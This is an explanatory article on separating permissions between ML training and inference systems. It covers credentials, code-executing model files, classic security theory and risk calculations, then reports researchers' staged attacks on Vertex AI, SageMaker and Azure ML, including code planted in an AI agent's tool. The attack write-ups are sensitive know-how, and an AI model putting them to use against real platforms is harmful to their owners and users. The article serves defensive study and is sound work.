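# Privilege separation between training and inference systems in machine-learning platforms

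## How training and inference are connected, and what can be shared between them

A machine-learning platform is the set of systems an organisation uses to prepare data, train models, store them and run them for users. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. The two need different data and permissions, but an organisation can run both without separating them. If they share machines, accounts or keys, an intruder who takes over a program on one side can often reach the other.

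Privilege separation means splitting a system into parts with different permissions, so that an intruder who takes over one part does not gain the permissions of the others. On an ML platform, the main tools for this are virtual machines, service accounts with narrow permissions, credentials that expire quickly, and hardware security modules (HSMs), which are tamper-resistant devices that use cryptographic keys on request without releasing them. Security engineers judge the separation by what an intruder can read, change or run after taking over one component. Good separation limits lateral movement, which is the use of access to one system to get into another.

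### One model's path to production

Suppose a bank wants a model that flags fraudulent payments. A data scientist starts in a notebook, an interactive document for writing code and running it piece by piece. The notebook reads samples of past payments, runs whatever libraries the data scientist installs, and starts training jobs. A training job is a program that produces or updates a model's weights. It needs the full data set, the training code and often a base model from outside the bank, and writes candidate models to storage.

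Only the best candidate models enter the model registry, the store from which production takes its models. A person or an automatic test approves them there. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes the notebook, the rented cloud machines, the storage for candidates and the registry as the core of a training environment. Hawkins works for X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems with their consent, and points out that an intruder can also use the registry to identify which models are worth stealing.

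A release job then moves the approved model from the training side to the inference side. It needs to read that model and change what runs in production, but it doesn't need the payment records. The last component in the chain is the inference endpoint, a running service that loads the model file when it starts, then receives live payments, returns scores and writes logs. The endpoint needs to read the model file but never to write one.

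Training and inference systems can have almost the same permissions. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* lists minimum permissions for each step on SageMaker, the managed ML platform of Amazon's cloud business. Both a training job and a container that serves a model may read storage, fetch software images, and write logs and metrics. (A container is a packaged program that shares its host's operating-system kernel with other containers.) The only difference is that the training job may also write to storage. In their basic form, both policies cover every storage bucket in the account, so the serving container can read the training data too, unless a bucket's own rules forbid it or someone narrows the policy to the one model file the container needs. AWS supplies the narrower version, but the customer has to fill in the names.

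Training and inference differ more in their risks than in their permissions. Training jobs run a lot of third-party code, including libraries and downloaded models, alongside unfinished experiments. They also read data in bulk, so an attacker who hijacks one job may be able to copy an entire data set. An inference endpoint usually runs less code and changes it less often, but it continuously takes input from untrusted users and handles live customer data. Reinforcement learning blurs this division because it runs inference during training.

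### How a program gets its permissions

A program uses a service account, an identity with its own permissions that belongs to a program rather than a person. According to Google Cloud, the most common arrangement is to attach the account to the machine or other resource that runs the program. Every application on that machine can then act as the account. AWS's counterpart is a role, a set of permissions that a service takes on while it runs a job. Cloud providers also create and manage some accounts themselves so that their services can act inside a customer's project. Google calls these service agents.

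The program must still prove that it may use the account, with either a static key or a short-lived token. A static key is effectively a file, and anyone with a copy can act as the account until somebody revokes the key. On Google Cloud, these keys never expire by default, while access tokens last one hour. Google also stops a program from using a token to generate a new one for the same account, since a thief could otherwise renew a stolen token indefinitely.

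Tokens usually come from the metadata service, a local address on a cloud machine that provides the credentials of the attached service account. Google Cloud documents this as the route for programs that need a token directly. The service requires no password, because running on the machine is sufficient authentication. Google Cloud's *About VM metadata* warns that any process able to query the address can read every value there, and that customers must isolate any process that should not have that access. This matters particularly for training, because a tampered library inside a training job can obtain the same token as the job. The one-hour limit offers little protection against an intruder who is still on the machine and can request another token.

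An intruder who is not on the machine may still be able to collect credentials through a public web server if a flaw lets outsiders make the server fetch addresses of their choice, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1552.005 Cloud Instance Metadata API*, part of a catalogue of attack techniques. An inference endpoint that fetches images or documents for its users is exposed to this kind of flaw.

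Many platforms run on a cluster, a group of machines (nodes) that one piece of software, commonly Kubernetes, manages together. Kubernetes has its own service accounts. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, a workload with no assigned account gets the default account of its namespace, a named partition of the cluster. Kubernetes also puts the account's token inside the workload unless an administrator turns this off. Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has supplied short-lived tokens that rotate automatically instead of static ones.

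The Kubernetes default account has almost no permissions, but the default account for ordinary virtual machines on Google Cloud receives Editor, a broad role over the whole project, unless the organisation has disabled the automatic grant. Google strongly recommends disabling it.

Programs often receive passwords and keys for other systems, such as a database or an outside service, through environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, lists this practice as a weakness when the values are unencrypted. Child processes can read the variables, including processes that run third-party dependencies with no need for them, and the values can leak into logs. Kubernetes can deliver a secret as a variable or as a file. The Kubernetes project warns administrators that, either way,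 a user who is allowed to start a workload that uses a secret can learn its value, even if policy forbids that user from reading it directly.

Hawkins reports that environment variables on cloud training machines "frequently" include credentials for company data stores or experiment-tracking servers, and describes a notebook containing a password in plain text. This is a practitioner's impression from client engagements and is not based on a count. It fits how people use notebooks, where pasting in a password is the quickest way to make a connection work.

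### Model files that run code

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats also hold instructions that run when the file is loaded.

The best-known case is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program for a simple virtual machine inside Python. Most of its instructions rebuild ordinary data, but some import and call Python functions, which is how complicated objects restore themselves. The format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so an attacker can write a file that calls the operating system while the model is loading. Researchers have found malicious pickle models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and some of them stole credentials.

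SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only weights, so its files contain no code to execute. But in March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle files. PyTorch, the main framework for building models, now uses a restricted loader by default. It permits only a short list of functions, which blocks the obvious way to run malicious code from the files it can load. However, Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 held at least one model that the loader rejects. Some library maintainers turn the restriction off to keep their models working.

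Changing the file format does not help when a model comes with separate Python code. New designs often need such code because standard libraries cannot run them. If the user turns on a setting to trust this code, the loading library downloads and runs it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. These include DeepSeek-R1, one of the most prominent open models of 2025, and nearly two thirds are for text generation. The figure counts every repository with its own code, whether or not that code is malicious.

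Malicious code in a model file runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. Code in a poisoned base model therefore runs with the training job's permissions. If the training job then writes a poisoned file and the release job passes it on, the code in that file runs with the endpoint's permissions. Separate accounts alone do not prevent this, because the platform is designed to deliver files from training to inference.

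### Four weaknesses

Co-location means running training and inference workloads on the same machines. Containers on one node share a kernel, so a program that breaks out of its container may be able to read the files, memory and access tokens of other containers on that node. A virtual machine is harder to break out of because it runs its own kernel on emulated hardware. Co-location saves money because each workload can use processors that the other would leave idle.

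A platform can put every workload on its own machine and still give training components access to production. A training job might have permission to replace the live model, or to read customer records it used once for an experiment. One ready-made AWS policy for SageMaker jobs allows them to access stored data, publish model packages and invoke functions elsewhere in the account. Whether that amounts to production access depends on who approves the packages and what the functions do.

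Sharing credentials between training and inference is convenient but weakens security. If a customer uses a single role for the notebook, the training job and the serving container, the policy AWS suggests allows every SageMaker action, even in its tightened version. An intruder in the serving container could then start training jobs and deploy models. AWS's *Identity and access management*, a whitepaper now kept only for historical reference, recommended separate roles for notebooks, processing jobs and training jobs, but said the notebook's role would work for all of them. The SageMaker setup for a new role also attaches a policy that AWS calls "fairly broad".

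Google's defaults separate training and inference better. According to Google Cloud, custom training code on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, runs by default as a service agent, while a deployed model runs under a different account whose only guaranteed access is to read model files. The separation is incomplete in batch inference, where the platform answers a large stored set of requests at once, because the platform's service agent still fetches the data even if the customer has configured an account with fewer permissions.

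Weak isolation between environments comes from how an organisation divides its cloud resources. An environment is a complete working copy of the platform for one purpose, such as development or production. AWS's *Best practices* recommends separate accounts for experimentation, development, testing and production, plus further accounts for shared tools and central data, so even carefully separated environments have some parts in common. Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, gives its data scientists three separate workspaces with one registry between them, so that models and data can move easily. Models need a shared point like this to reach production, but isolation is weak if every workspace can write to it or if production accepts whatever appears there.

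### An example platform

These arrangements can be compared using a small imaginary platform with four components: a notebook, a training job, a release job and an inference endpoint. It has six resources worth protecting: training data, write access to candidate models, read access to approved models, inference logs, customer data and the right to deploy. The following assignment is reasonable under least privilege, the rule that each program gets only the permissions its task needs.

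| Component | Training data | Write candidate models | Read approved models | Inference logs | Customer data | Right to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Training job | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Release job | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Inference endpoint | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The components hold eight of 24 possible permissions. The table omits some details, such as the difference between reading and writing logs, and is based on the assumption that approval happens outside all four components. A bank that retrained its model on recent requests would have to add inference logs to the training job's row.

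Deployment is treated as a separate resource because permission to use an endpoint is different from permission to control it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* gives the example of an account that may send requests to an endpoint but not control it. The right to deploy also gives more access than its column shows. The release job cannot read customer data, but an intruder who controls it could deploy a model whose code can.

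## What security theory predicts about separated systems

The permissions on the example platform follow a principle much older than cloud computing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information, three of which apply directly to splitting a platform.

The first is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that narrower permissions limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to check after someone misuses a permission. On the example platform, only the release job can deploy, so an unexplained deployment leaves one program to check.

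Separation of privilege, a different idea from privilege separation, is the two-key rule that banks use for safe-deposit boxes. If different people or programs hold the two keys, no single deception can open the lock. A platform follows this rule if a model needs both a passed test and a person's approval before release, and no single component can supply both.

Least common mechanism means sharing as little machinery as possible, because every shared part is a possible path between its users. On an ML platform, the shared parts include a node's kernel, the model registry and the system that issues credentials. No platform can remove them all, but Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, so a violation is a reason to review the design carefully, but not necessarily to reject it.

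### The confused deputy

Giving a program narrow permissions doesn't help much if an outsider can get it to misuse them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts the classic case, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler that collected usage statistics, so the operators let it write files in its own directory, which also held the company's billing file. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

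Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would then have to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it.

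A release job is like the compiler because it has the right to deploy and takes instructions about which model to deploy. If a training job can specify any file and any destination, an intruder in the training job can deploy through the release job without holding the right to deploy. In a capability design, the approval step would grant the release job the right to deploy one approved model to one endpoint, and the training job could not choose either.

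### Biba's integrity rule

A trusted program can also go wrong by taking in bad input. Ken Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) addresses this by giving every program and file an integrity level. The report contains three policies. According to Young's University of Texas lecture *Modeling Integrity*, only the strict one had much lasting influence, and it is the one people usually mean by the Biba model.

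The strict policy's two main rules are that a program may read only files at its own level or higher, and may write only to files at its own level or lower. Running a file counts as reading it. Together the rules guarantee that information never moves to a higher level, because a program can't write to a file above the level of anything it has read. The same holds at each step in a chain of programs.

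Training jobs run downloaded code and models, so they belong at a low level. An endpoint that handles customer data belongs at a high level. But the endpoint has to load a model that training produced, which the strict policy forbids, so an organisation can't apply that policy across its platform and still release models.

Biba's two looser policies are closer to what a platform can do. Under the low-water-mark policy, a program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read, so an endpoint that loads an unchecked model becomes as untrusted as the training job. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything but has to validate it. This is less secure, as Biba acknowledges, because security then depends entirely on the quality of the check.

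### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

The best-known demonstration of privilege separation is in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its server needs full control of the machine for a few tasks, such as checking passwords. It used to run all its code with that control, so a bug in any part could give an attacker the same control.

Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split the server into two processes. The unprivileged process handles all network traffic and has access only to an empty directory until the user logs in. The privileged process, called the monitor, accepts only the few requests that make sense at the current stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other. The monitor also signs data with the server's private key on request, but never sends the key to the unprivileged process.

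Splitting OpenSSH moved 67.7% of the code out of the privileged part, counting outside libraries, and 75% of OpenSSH's own code. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000, and a typical login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. In what they called a back-of-the-envelope analysis, they estimated that two thirds of future bugs would no longer give an attacker extra permissions, assuming that bugs are spread evenly through the code. The five real flaws they examined are more convincing evidence. The split would have contained all five, including some that nobody knew about when they built it.

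Flaws in the remaining third can still be serious. In 2024 the security company Qualys found one that let attackers take full control of many Linux machines without logging in. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, explains that the flaw was in the privileged code, which runs with full permissions and no sandbox. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* calls it the first OpenSSH flaw of its kind in nearly two decades. That record is encouraging, though we can't tell from it how much separation contributed.

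OpenSSH's developers have continued to divide and shrink the exposed code. Release 10.0, from April 2025, put the login code in a separate program with its own memory. Release 10.5, from August 2026, moved a check earlier so that less code handles a visitor's key before login.

In the 2003 design, the unprivileged process hands its working data to the monitor after login, and the monitor starts a new process to take over. The new process unpacks the data, so corrupt data can't harm the monitor. A release job that copies a model without opening it gets the same protection, but the endpoint doesn't, because it has to load the file. OpenSSH's two halves communicate through a short list of fixed requests, whereas training sends production a large file that may contain a program.

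### Reach as paths in a graph

To work out what an intruder could reach, analysts draw the system as a graph. Each point is an identity or a resource, and an arrow from one point to another means that control of the first gives access to the second. An attack graph is a more detailed version. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) describes the attack graphs that MulVAL, a widely studied tool, produces. They link facts about a system to possible attack steps, the privileges those steps yield and the attacker's final goal. Unlike a list of weaknesses, an attack graph shows how several of them combine.

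Cloud permissions fit this form well. *CloudLens* (2024) records each one as an identity, a permission and the thing it applies to. Some permissions create long paths, because an identity allowed to assume a second role gains everything that role can do, and an identity allowed to add permissions can extend the graph.

Reach includes everything an intruder can get to through a chain of permissions, however long, so a review that checks only direct permissions will miss some of it. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a paper on cloud investigations, points out that underestimating reach is worse than overestimating it, because underestimates push the most important asset down the list of things to fix.

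Ordinary attack graphs also leave out some of the ways an attack can spread through an ML platform. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extended MulVAL to cover 15 kinds of asset, from the data store to the monitoring of live models. The extended graph can show, for example, that changing a file of training data affects the decisions of a model running elsewhere, as well as the machine that holds the file.

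### The example platform under three designs

The following calculations assume that nobody takes over the release job, which only copies files and never opens them. They also assume that a malicious model file gets through approval.

In design A, all components share one account. An intruder who takes over any component gains that account's permissions and can reach all six resources.

In design B, each component has its own account with the permissions in the earlier table. An intruder in the training job can directly access the training data and write to candidate models. The intruder can then use a model file with malicious code to gain the endpoint's permissions, which add approved models, inference logs and customer data. That brings the total to five resources, with only the right to deploy still out of reach.

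Design C keeps the separate accounts, and the endpoint accepts only signed model files in a format that can't contain code. This cuts the path from training to the endpoint, so the training job's reach falls to two. Both conditions are necessary because a signature proves only that somebody approved the file, which could still contain malicious code, and a safe format doesn't stop an intruder from swapping one model for another.

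In design C, an intruder in the training job can still alter the weights. The bank's fraud model might then fail to flag payments from certain accounts, even though the intruder never accessed the endpoint. The count of resources doesn't capture this harm, which is the kind Bitton and colleagues wanted attack graphs to include.

Calculating risk from reach requires the annual chance that an intruder takes over each component. This example uses invented figures of 5% for the notebook, 3% for the endpoint and 2% for the training job.

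Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, give the formula. If compromises are independent, multiply together the chances that each component with a path to the resource stays safe, then subtract the result from one. For customer data this gives:

- Design A, where all three components have a path: 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 1 − 0.903 = 9.7%.
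- Design B, where the endpoint and the training job have one: 1 − (0.97 × 0.98) = 1 − 0.951 = 4.9%.
- Design C, where only the endpoint does: 1 − 0.97 = 3.0%.

Taipale and Lainio also score a whole system more simply, by multiplying each component's probability by its reach and adding the results. If all six resources count equally, the score is roughly the number of resources an intruder can be expected to reach in a year.

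| Design | Reach from notebook | Reach from training job | Reach from endpoint | Yearly chance that an intruder reaches customer data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one shared account | 6 | 6 | 6 | 9.7% | 0.60 |
| B: separate accounts | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4.9% | 0.24 |
| C: separate accounts and signed, code-free files | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.18 |

Most of the improvement on both measures comes from separate accounts. The signed files contribute relatively more to the improvement for customer data than to the improvement in the total score. The method allows a bank that cares mainly about customer data to give it a larger weight. Simple averages hide this kind of difference. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) proposes measuring the expected share of a network that an attack compromises, averaged over all starting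 points. This measure is easy to explain to managers, but a result of 30% doesn't show which parts of the network would be compromised.

The table's results for design B also depend on an intruder in the notebook being unable to choose the code a training job runs. But data scientists normally start jobs from notebooks. If the intruder can do the same with malicious code, the notebook's reach rises from one resource to five. The chance of losing customer data then returns to 9.7%, the same as without separate accounts, while in design C it stays at 3.0%.

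Taipale and Lainio treat separation as a delegation problem, in which an attacker who takes over one identity also gets the credentials of those below it. In 195 of 230 small synthetic cases, designs that fixed the boundaries first did worse than designs that chose boundaries and delegation together. In a separate simulation of a 32-service application, splitting the system into several domains cut the expected impact by up to 36%. The compromise probabilities were also synthetic, so this result illustrates what splitting a system can achieve under assumed risks and doesn't predict the reduction a real company would see.

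### Failed boundaries and correlated compromises

The three designs assume that the components can't get at each other except through their permissions and the files they exchange. Suppose instead that the components of design C run on shared nodes, and that an intruder in the notebook or the training job has a 10% chance of breaking through to the endpoint. This figure is also invented. The notebook then adds a risk of 5% × 10% = 0.5%, and the training job adds 2% × 10% = 0.2%:

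1 − (0.97 × 0.995 × 0.998) = 1 − 0.963 = 3.7%.

The result would be 6.4% if the boundary failed half the time, and 9.7% if it always failed, the same as with one shared account. We can't tell from theory which figure is realistic. Provos and colleagues likewise assumed that the operating system's interface was secure. Testing such assumptions requires attacking real boundaries.

The other large assumption is that compromises are independent. One malicious library might be installed in both the training job and the endpoint, or one stolen administrator password might open everything. Such correlation can't raise the risk above the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 10% in A, 5% in B and 3% in C, but it can remove much of the benefit of separation. If the compromises overlap as much as possible, the probability that an intruder reaches customer data is 5% in A and 3% in both B and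 C. Signing the model files then adds no protection for customer data, because anyone who could have used a malicious model file is already in the endpoint.

Shared credential systems add another risk. Taipale and Lainio show that if services in several domains accept credentials from the same issuer, an intruder who controls the issuer can cross all the boundaries between those domains at once. With an invented 1% chance that the issuer is compromised, the figure for design C rises from 3.0% to 1 − (0.97 × 0.99) = 4.0%, however carefully the bank has separated its accounts. Taipale and Lainio take all such probabilities as inputs and do not estimate them. They also leave out attacks through the software supply chain, which could put the same malicious library on both sides of an ML platform.

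## Attacks staged by researchers on the identities of managed ML platforms

The probabilities in the previous section were invented, but researchers have tested some of the attack paths on the managed ML platforms of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They started with a small permission, such as the right to view a cluster, and looked for ways to use it to get more access. Several times they gained an identity that could read all the stored files in a customer's project or account. In one Azure test they gained ownership of a whole subscription, Azure's unit for managing and billing resources.

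A successful test proves that an attack path existed when the researchers tried it, but it is little evidence of how often attackers use that path, which nobody has measured. The researchers chose their targets and mostly worked in accounts they had set up, and failed attempts are less likely to be published. Most of the researchers also work for companies that sell tools for finding excessive permissions, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. According to the researchers, the providers have mostly disputed whether the findings count as flaws rather than whether the paths existed.

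Public incident lists don't supply the missing numbers. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) is an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, but it describes one of the staged tests below, so counting such entries would mix experiments with real attacks.

### Submitting a job means running code

In the simplest case, Unit 42's *ModeLeak* (2024), the researchers began with only the permission to create custom training jobs on Vertex AI, as Google's platform was then called. A custom job runs whatever program the user supplies. Google runs the job under an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent, in a tenant project that Google manages for the customer.

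The researchers' program could therefore get that service agent's credentials from the metadata service. Those credentials let it list every service account in the customer's own project, read, write, create and delete storage buckets, and access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The permission to create jobs included none of these rights. The researchers also downloaded software images from Google's internal repositories but couldn't determine how far that access extended.

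SC Media noted in its report on the findings that running a custom job is similar to running code. A user who can submit a job can therefore run code with the permissions of the job's identity, including any that the user lacks. On the example platform, an intruder in the notebook could use this to reach five resources instead of one.

Google told Unit 42 that it had fixed the specific issues, but Unit 42 didn't describe the fix, and the default identity hasn't changed. Google Cloud cites the service agent's access to BigQuery and storage as one reason for customers to attach their own account. In January 2026, another team found that a token from the Custom Code Service Agent could still read from and write to both.

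### Viewing rights that gave control of a machine

In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) of XM Cyber, a company that sells software for mapping attack paths, examined the managed clusters that Vertex AI offers for Ray. Ray is an open-source library that spreads ML work over many machines. The researchers' attack required only two permissions, to list these clusters and to view their details. Both are part of the platform's standard Viewer role, which an administrator would expect to be read-only.

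The two permissions also gave access to an interactive session with full control of the cluster's main machine. The Custom Code Service Agent was attached to that machine, so anyone in the session could get the agent's token.

The service agent's role included the right to issue access tokens for other service accounts, which could have let an attacker move through a much longer chain of accounts. The researchers couldn't use this right because the agent's token had a limited scope. A scope restricts which services will accept a token, whatever permissions the account has. Within that limit, a user with viewing rights could still read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data.

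Google replied that the service was "working as intended" and forwarded the report to its product team, which would decide whether to change anything. ThaiCERT's *Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Discovered in Google Vertex AI* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, instead called the finding a high-severity vulnerability caused by insecure defaults.

Google had not changed the default or promised a fix when Shparaga and Hasson published. They advised customers to withhold the two permissions from anyone who doesn't need to use the machines. Google Cloud documents a setting that makes every workload on a computing resource run under the customer's own service account. If the customer leaves it off, the workloads run as the Custom Code Service Agent.

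### Deployed models and agents

The second half of ModeLeak began with a deployed model instead of a training job. The researchers altered a model so it would run their program and deployed it in a test project. In a real attack, a data scientist might import such a model from a public site without knowing what it contained.

The program ran under the account that Google used for online predictions. This account had only read permissions in the tenant project, and the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. But it could read the software images and files of every model deployed from the customer's project. These included adapters, the extra weights produced by fine-tuning a large language model on the customer's data. Google had disabled the export button for these language models in its web console, but the account could still copy the adapter files from storage.

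The example platform has only one endpoint, so its permissions table can't show this problem. A platform with 20 endpoints needs to separate them from each other as well as from training, and they aren't separated if a single account can read all 20 models. Unit 42 advised customers to let very few people deploy models into a project that holds sensitive ones, and to keep test and production environments apart. Google's fixes also covered this finding, but in 2026 Unit 42 again reached other deployments' models, through an account with the same name.

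AI agents create a similar risk. They use a language model to choose actions and carry them out by calling pieces of code known as tools. In their second test, Shparaga and Hasson started with permission to update an existing agent on Google's Agent Engine. They put their own code in one of the agent's tools, and it ran when someone used that tool. This gave them access to the service's default identity for agents, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, which could read users' chat sessions, the agents' stored memories and files in the project's storage buckets. They needed no storage permission in the victim's project to make the update, because the service accepted files from a public bucket in any account.

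In March 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described how other researchers had obtained the same identity by deploying an agent they had built. They could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. On Google's side, they downloaded private software images that form the core of the service and found deployment files that named internal projects and buckets.

Some barriers did hold. The researchers could not access one of the internal buckets named in the files. The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the service agent had no permissions there by default, so the researchers couldn't read anyone's mail. This was the reverse of the Ray test, where a narrow scope had limited a broad role. Google also confirmed that the service agent could not alter the production images, which would have been a way to attack other customers.

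Google responded by rewriting its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account. It also changed the deployment process, so the code that Unit 42 published may no longer work.

Agent Engine is now called Agent Runtime, and developers can give each agent its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, the tokens for these identities work only from the agent's own runtime environment, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. Malicious code inside the agent could still use them, because it runs in that environment. The feature is also optional. An agent still runs as the default service agent if the developer specifies neither an identity type nor a service account, according to Google Cloud's reference page *vertexai.genai.types.IdentityType*, last updated on 29 May 2026.

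### A model upload that outsiders could hijack

The attacks described so far required either some permission in the customer's project or a customer who deployed the attacker's model. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in the Vertex AI software development kit for Python that an attacker could exploit without either, from an unrelated Google Cloud project.

When a developer uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, the kit generated a bucket name from the project's identifier and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider who knew the identifier, which is often public, could create the bucket first. The kit checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it. It then uploaded the model to the outsider's bucket, where the outsider could replace the file before a Google service agent collected it. The replacement was a pickle file, so its code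 ran when the customer deployed the model.

This is another case of the confused deputy problem. A trusted service agent read a file from the location the kit had given it without checking whether it should use that location.

The attack required two common conditions: the default bucket did not already exist in that region, and the developer relied on the default name. The attacker also had to replace the upload before the service agent read it. Unit 42 measured about 2.5 seconds between the upload and the read, and its program made the replacement in about 1.4 seconds, reliably enough for a demonstration.

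The malicious code ran in the tenant project under the same prediction account as in ModeLeak. It could read the models of other deployments there, including one complete model with its trained weights. In the customer's project, it could list BigQuery datasets and tables and see who had access to them, though Unit 42 didn't report reading the data. So Google's 2024 fixes had not permanently separated deployed models from one another, either because they were incomplete or because a later change undid them.

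The flaw was in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 of the kit. Unit 42 reported it on 5 March 2026, and within five days Google had assigned it top priority and top severity. Version 1.144.0, released on 31 March, added a random value to the bucket name, and version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, added the missing ownership check. Developers who installed the kit have to upgrade it themselves.

Unit 42 used a large language model to search the kit's code for cloud resources whose names an outsider could influence. The team reported that analysis which once took days had become much faster. Attackers can search public code the same way.

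### Default roles on SageMaker

On Amazon's SageMaker, a job's identity is an execution role that belongs to the customer, but AWS may create that role during setup. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* found that the quick setup option created a role that could read and write files in every storage bucket in the account.

Aqua's researchers staged an attack on SageMaker using a malicious model on Hugging Face. A Hugging Face model can include a script for handling requests, and SageMaker runs that script when it loads the model. Disabling trust in remote code didn't prevent this, because that setting controls only Hugging Face's own loading library. The attacker therefore needed no permissions in the user's account, but the user had to deploy the model.

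The script ran under the execution role and altered files that belonged to Glue, AWS's data-processing service. The next Glue job to run would leak its own credentials. Aqua also described a longer attack through the templates that administrators use to set up cloud resources. An intruder who changes a template can gain control of the whole account once an administrator deploys it. Write access to storage is dangerous here because other services keep their programs there.

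AWS limited the default SageMaker role to storage created during setup and told affected customers by email to restrict their existing roles. Roles created before the change keep their broad access until someone edits them. AWS also stated that SageMaker and the other services were operating as expected.

Other default permissions are similarly broad. When Ray sets up machines on AWS, it creates a role with full access to all storage. The Ray project had not replied to Aqua by the time of publication. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker*, the broad policy attached by SageMaker's quick setup also grants permissions over AWS's user sign-in service, which SageMaker uses to manage people who label data. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, from the online course Attacking Cloud Service Providers, recounts Unit 42's finding that a launch toolkit for AWS's Bedrock agents created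 a role so broad that one compromised agent could tamper with the software images and conversation memory of every other agent in the account.

### Running code by changing a file

An intruder who can't submit jobs may still be able to change a file that a job loads. Orca Security demonstrated this in 2025 on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's managed ML platform. The platform kept the scripts for each step of a training pipeline in a storage account linked to the customer's workspace. Orca created a user whose only permissions were to read and write to that storage account. As that user, Orca replaced one of the scripts, and the next scheduled job ran the new version.

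Orca's access depended on the identity attached to the machine that ran the job. Orca first retrieved a secret from the workspace's own key vault, which stores passwords and keys. It then reached a key vault outside the workspace by using an identity that the customer had assigned to the machine.

The worst case came from single sign-on, which Azure enabled by default on these machines. Single sign-on let code on a machine act as the person who had created the machine. In Orca's test that person owned the subscription, so the user with access only to storage could become an owner too. An attacker would have gained less from a machine whose creator had fewer rights.

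Microsoft told Orca that the behaviour was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the machine. It updated its documentation to make this clear, and later changed the platform so that jobs run from a snapshot of the code and editing a stored script no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. It also promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version of the programming interface. Orca still recommends restricting write access to the storage account, since a changed script could affect a component that someone registers or updates later. *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, from the security company NetSPI, covers the use of the same storage to reach users' notebooks.

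Hawkins found a similar path on SageMaker and listed the minimum permissions for three attacks there:

| Attack on SageMaker | Access to SageMaker | Access to storage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy models from the registry | read only | read only | the intruder has the model files |
| Replace a model with one that runs code | read only | full | code runs on the endpoint after deployment |
| Change a notebook's startup script | full | none listed | full control of the notebook's machine |

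The second attack requires no permission to deploy or change anything in SageMaker itself. The intruder replaces the stored file and waits for somebody to deploy the model. The equivalent on the example platform is the training job's permission to write candidate models, which gave the job access to the endpoint in design B.

Hawkins also described an attack through a company's code repository. The intruder used an access token left on a shared drive to change a training project's files, and the changed code ran on SageMaker when an automatic process or an employee fetched the latest version. In another scenario, the intruder used a data scientist's stolen Azure login to reach the notebook with the plain-text password for MLflow, an open-source system for tracking experiments and storing models. That password was enough to download models from MLflow's registry. In a third scenario, the intruder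 used a phished Azure access token to replace a model and run code on its endpoint.

Hawkins and colleagues had carried out these scenarios during engagements for clients, so the evidence comes from working companies as well as test accounts. But they give no count of clients or failed attempts, and companies that hire a team to attack them aren't a random sample. All seven scenarios start with valid credentials. They show what an intruder can do with a stolen login on a platform that works as designed, so the providers had no flaw to fix.

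The remedies are therefore mostly up to the customer. Hawkins recommends restricting access to the storage behind the registry, setting expiry dates on access tokens and checking that nobody has altered a model. Hawkins also published queries to run on activity logs, including one that flags accounts that list, download and then overwrite SageMaker models within 24 hours.

### The dispute over defaults

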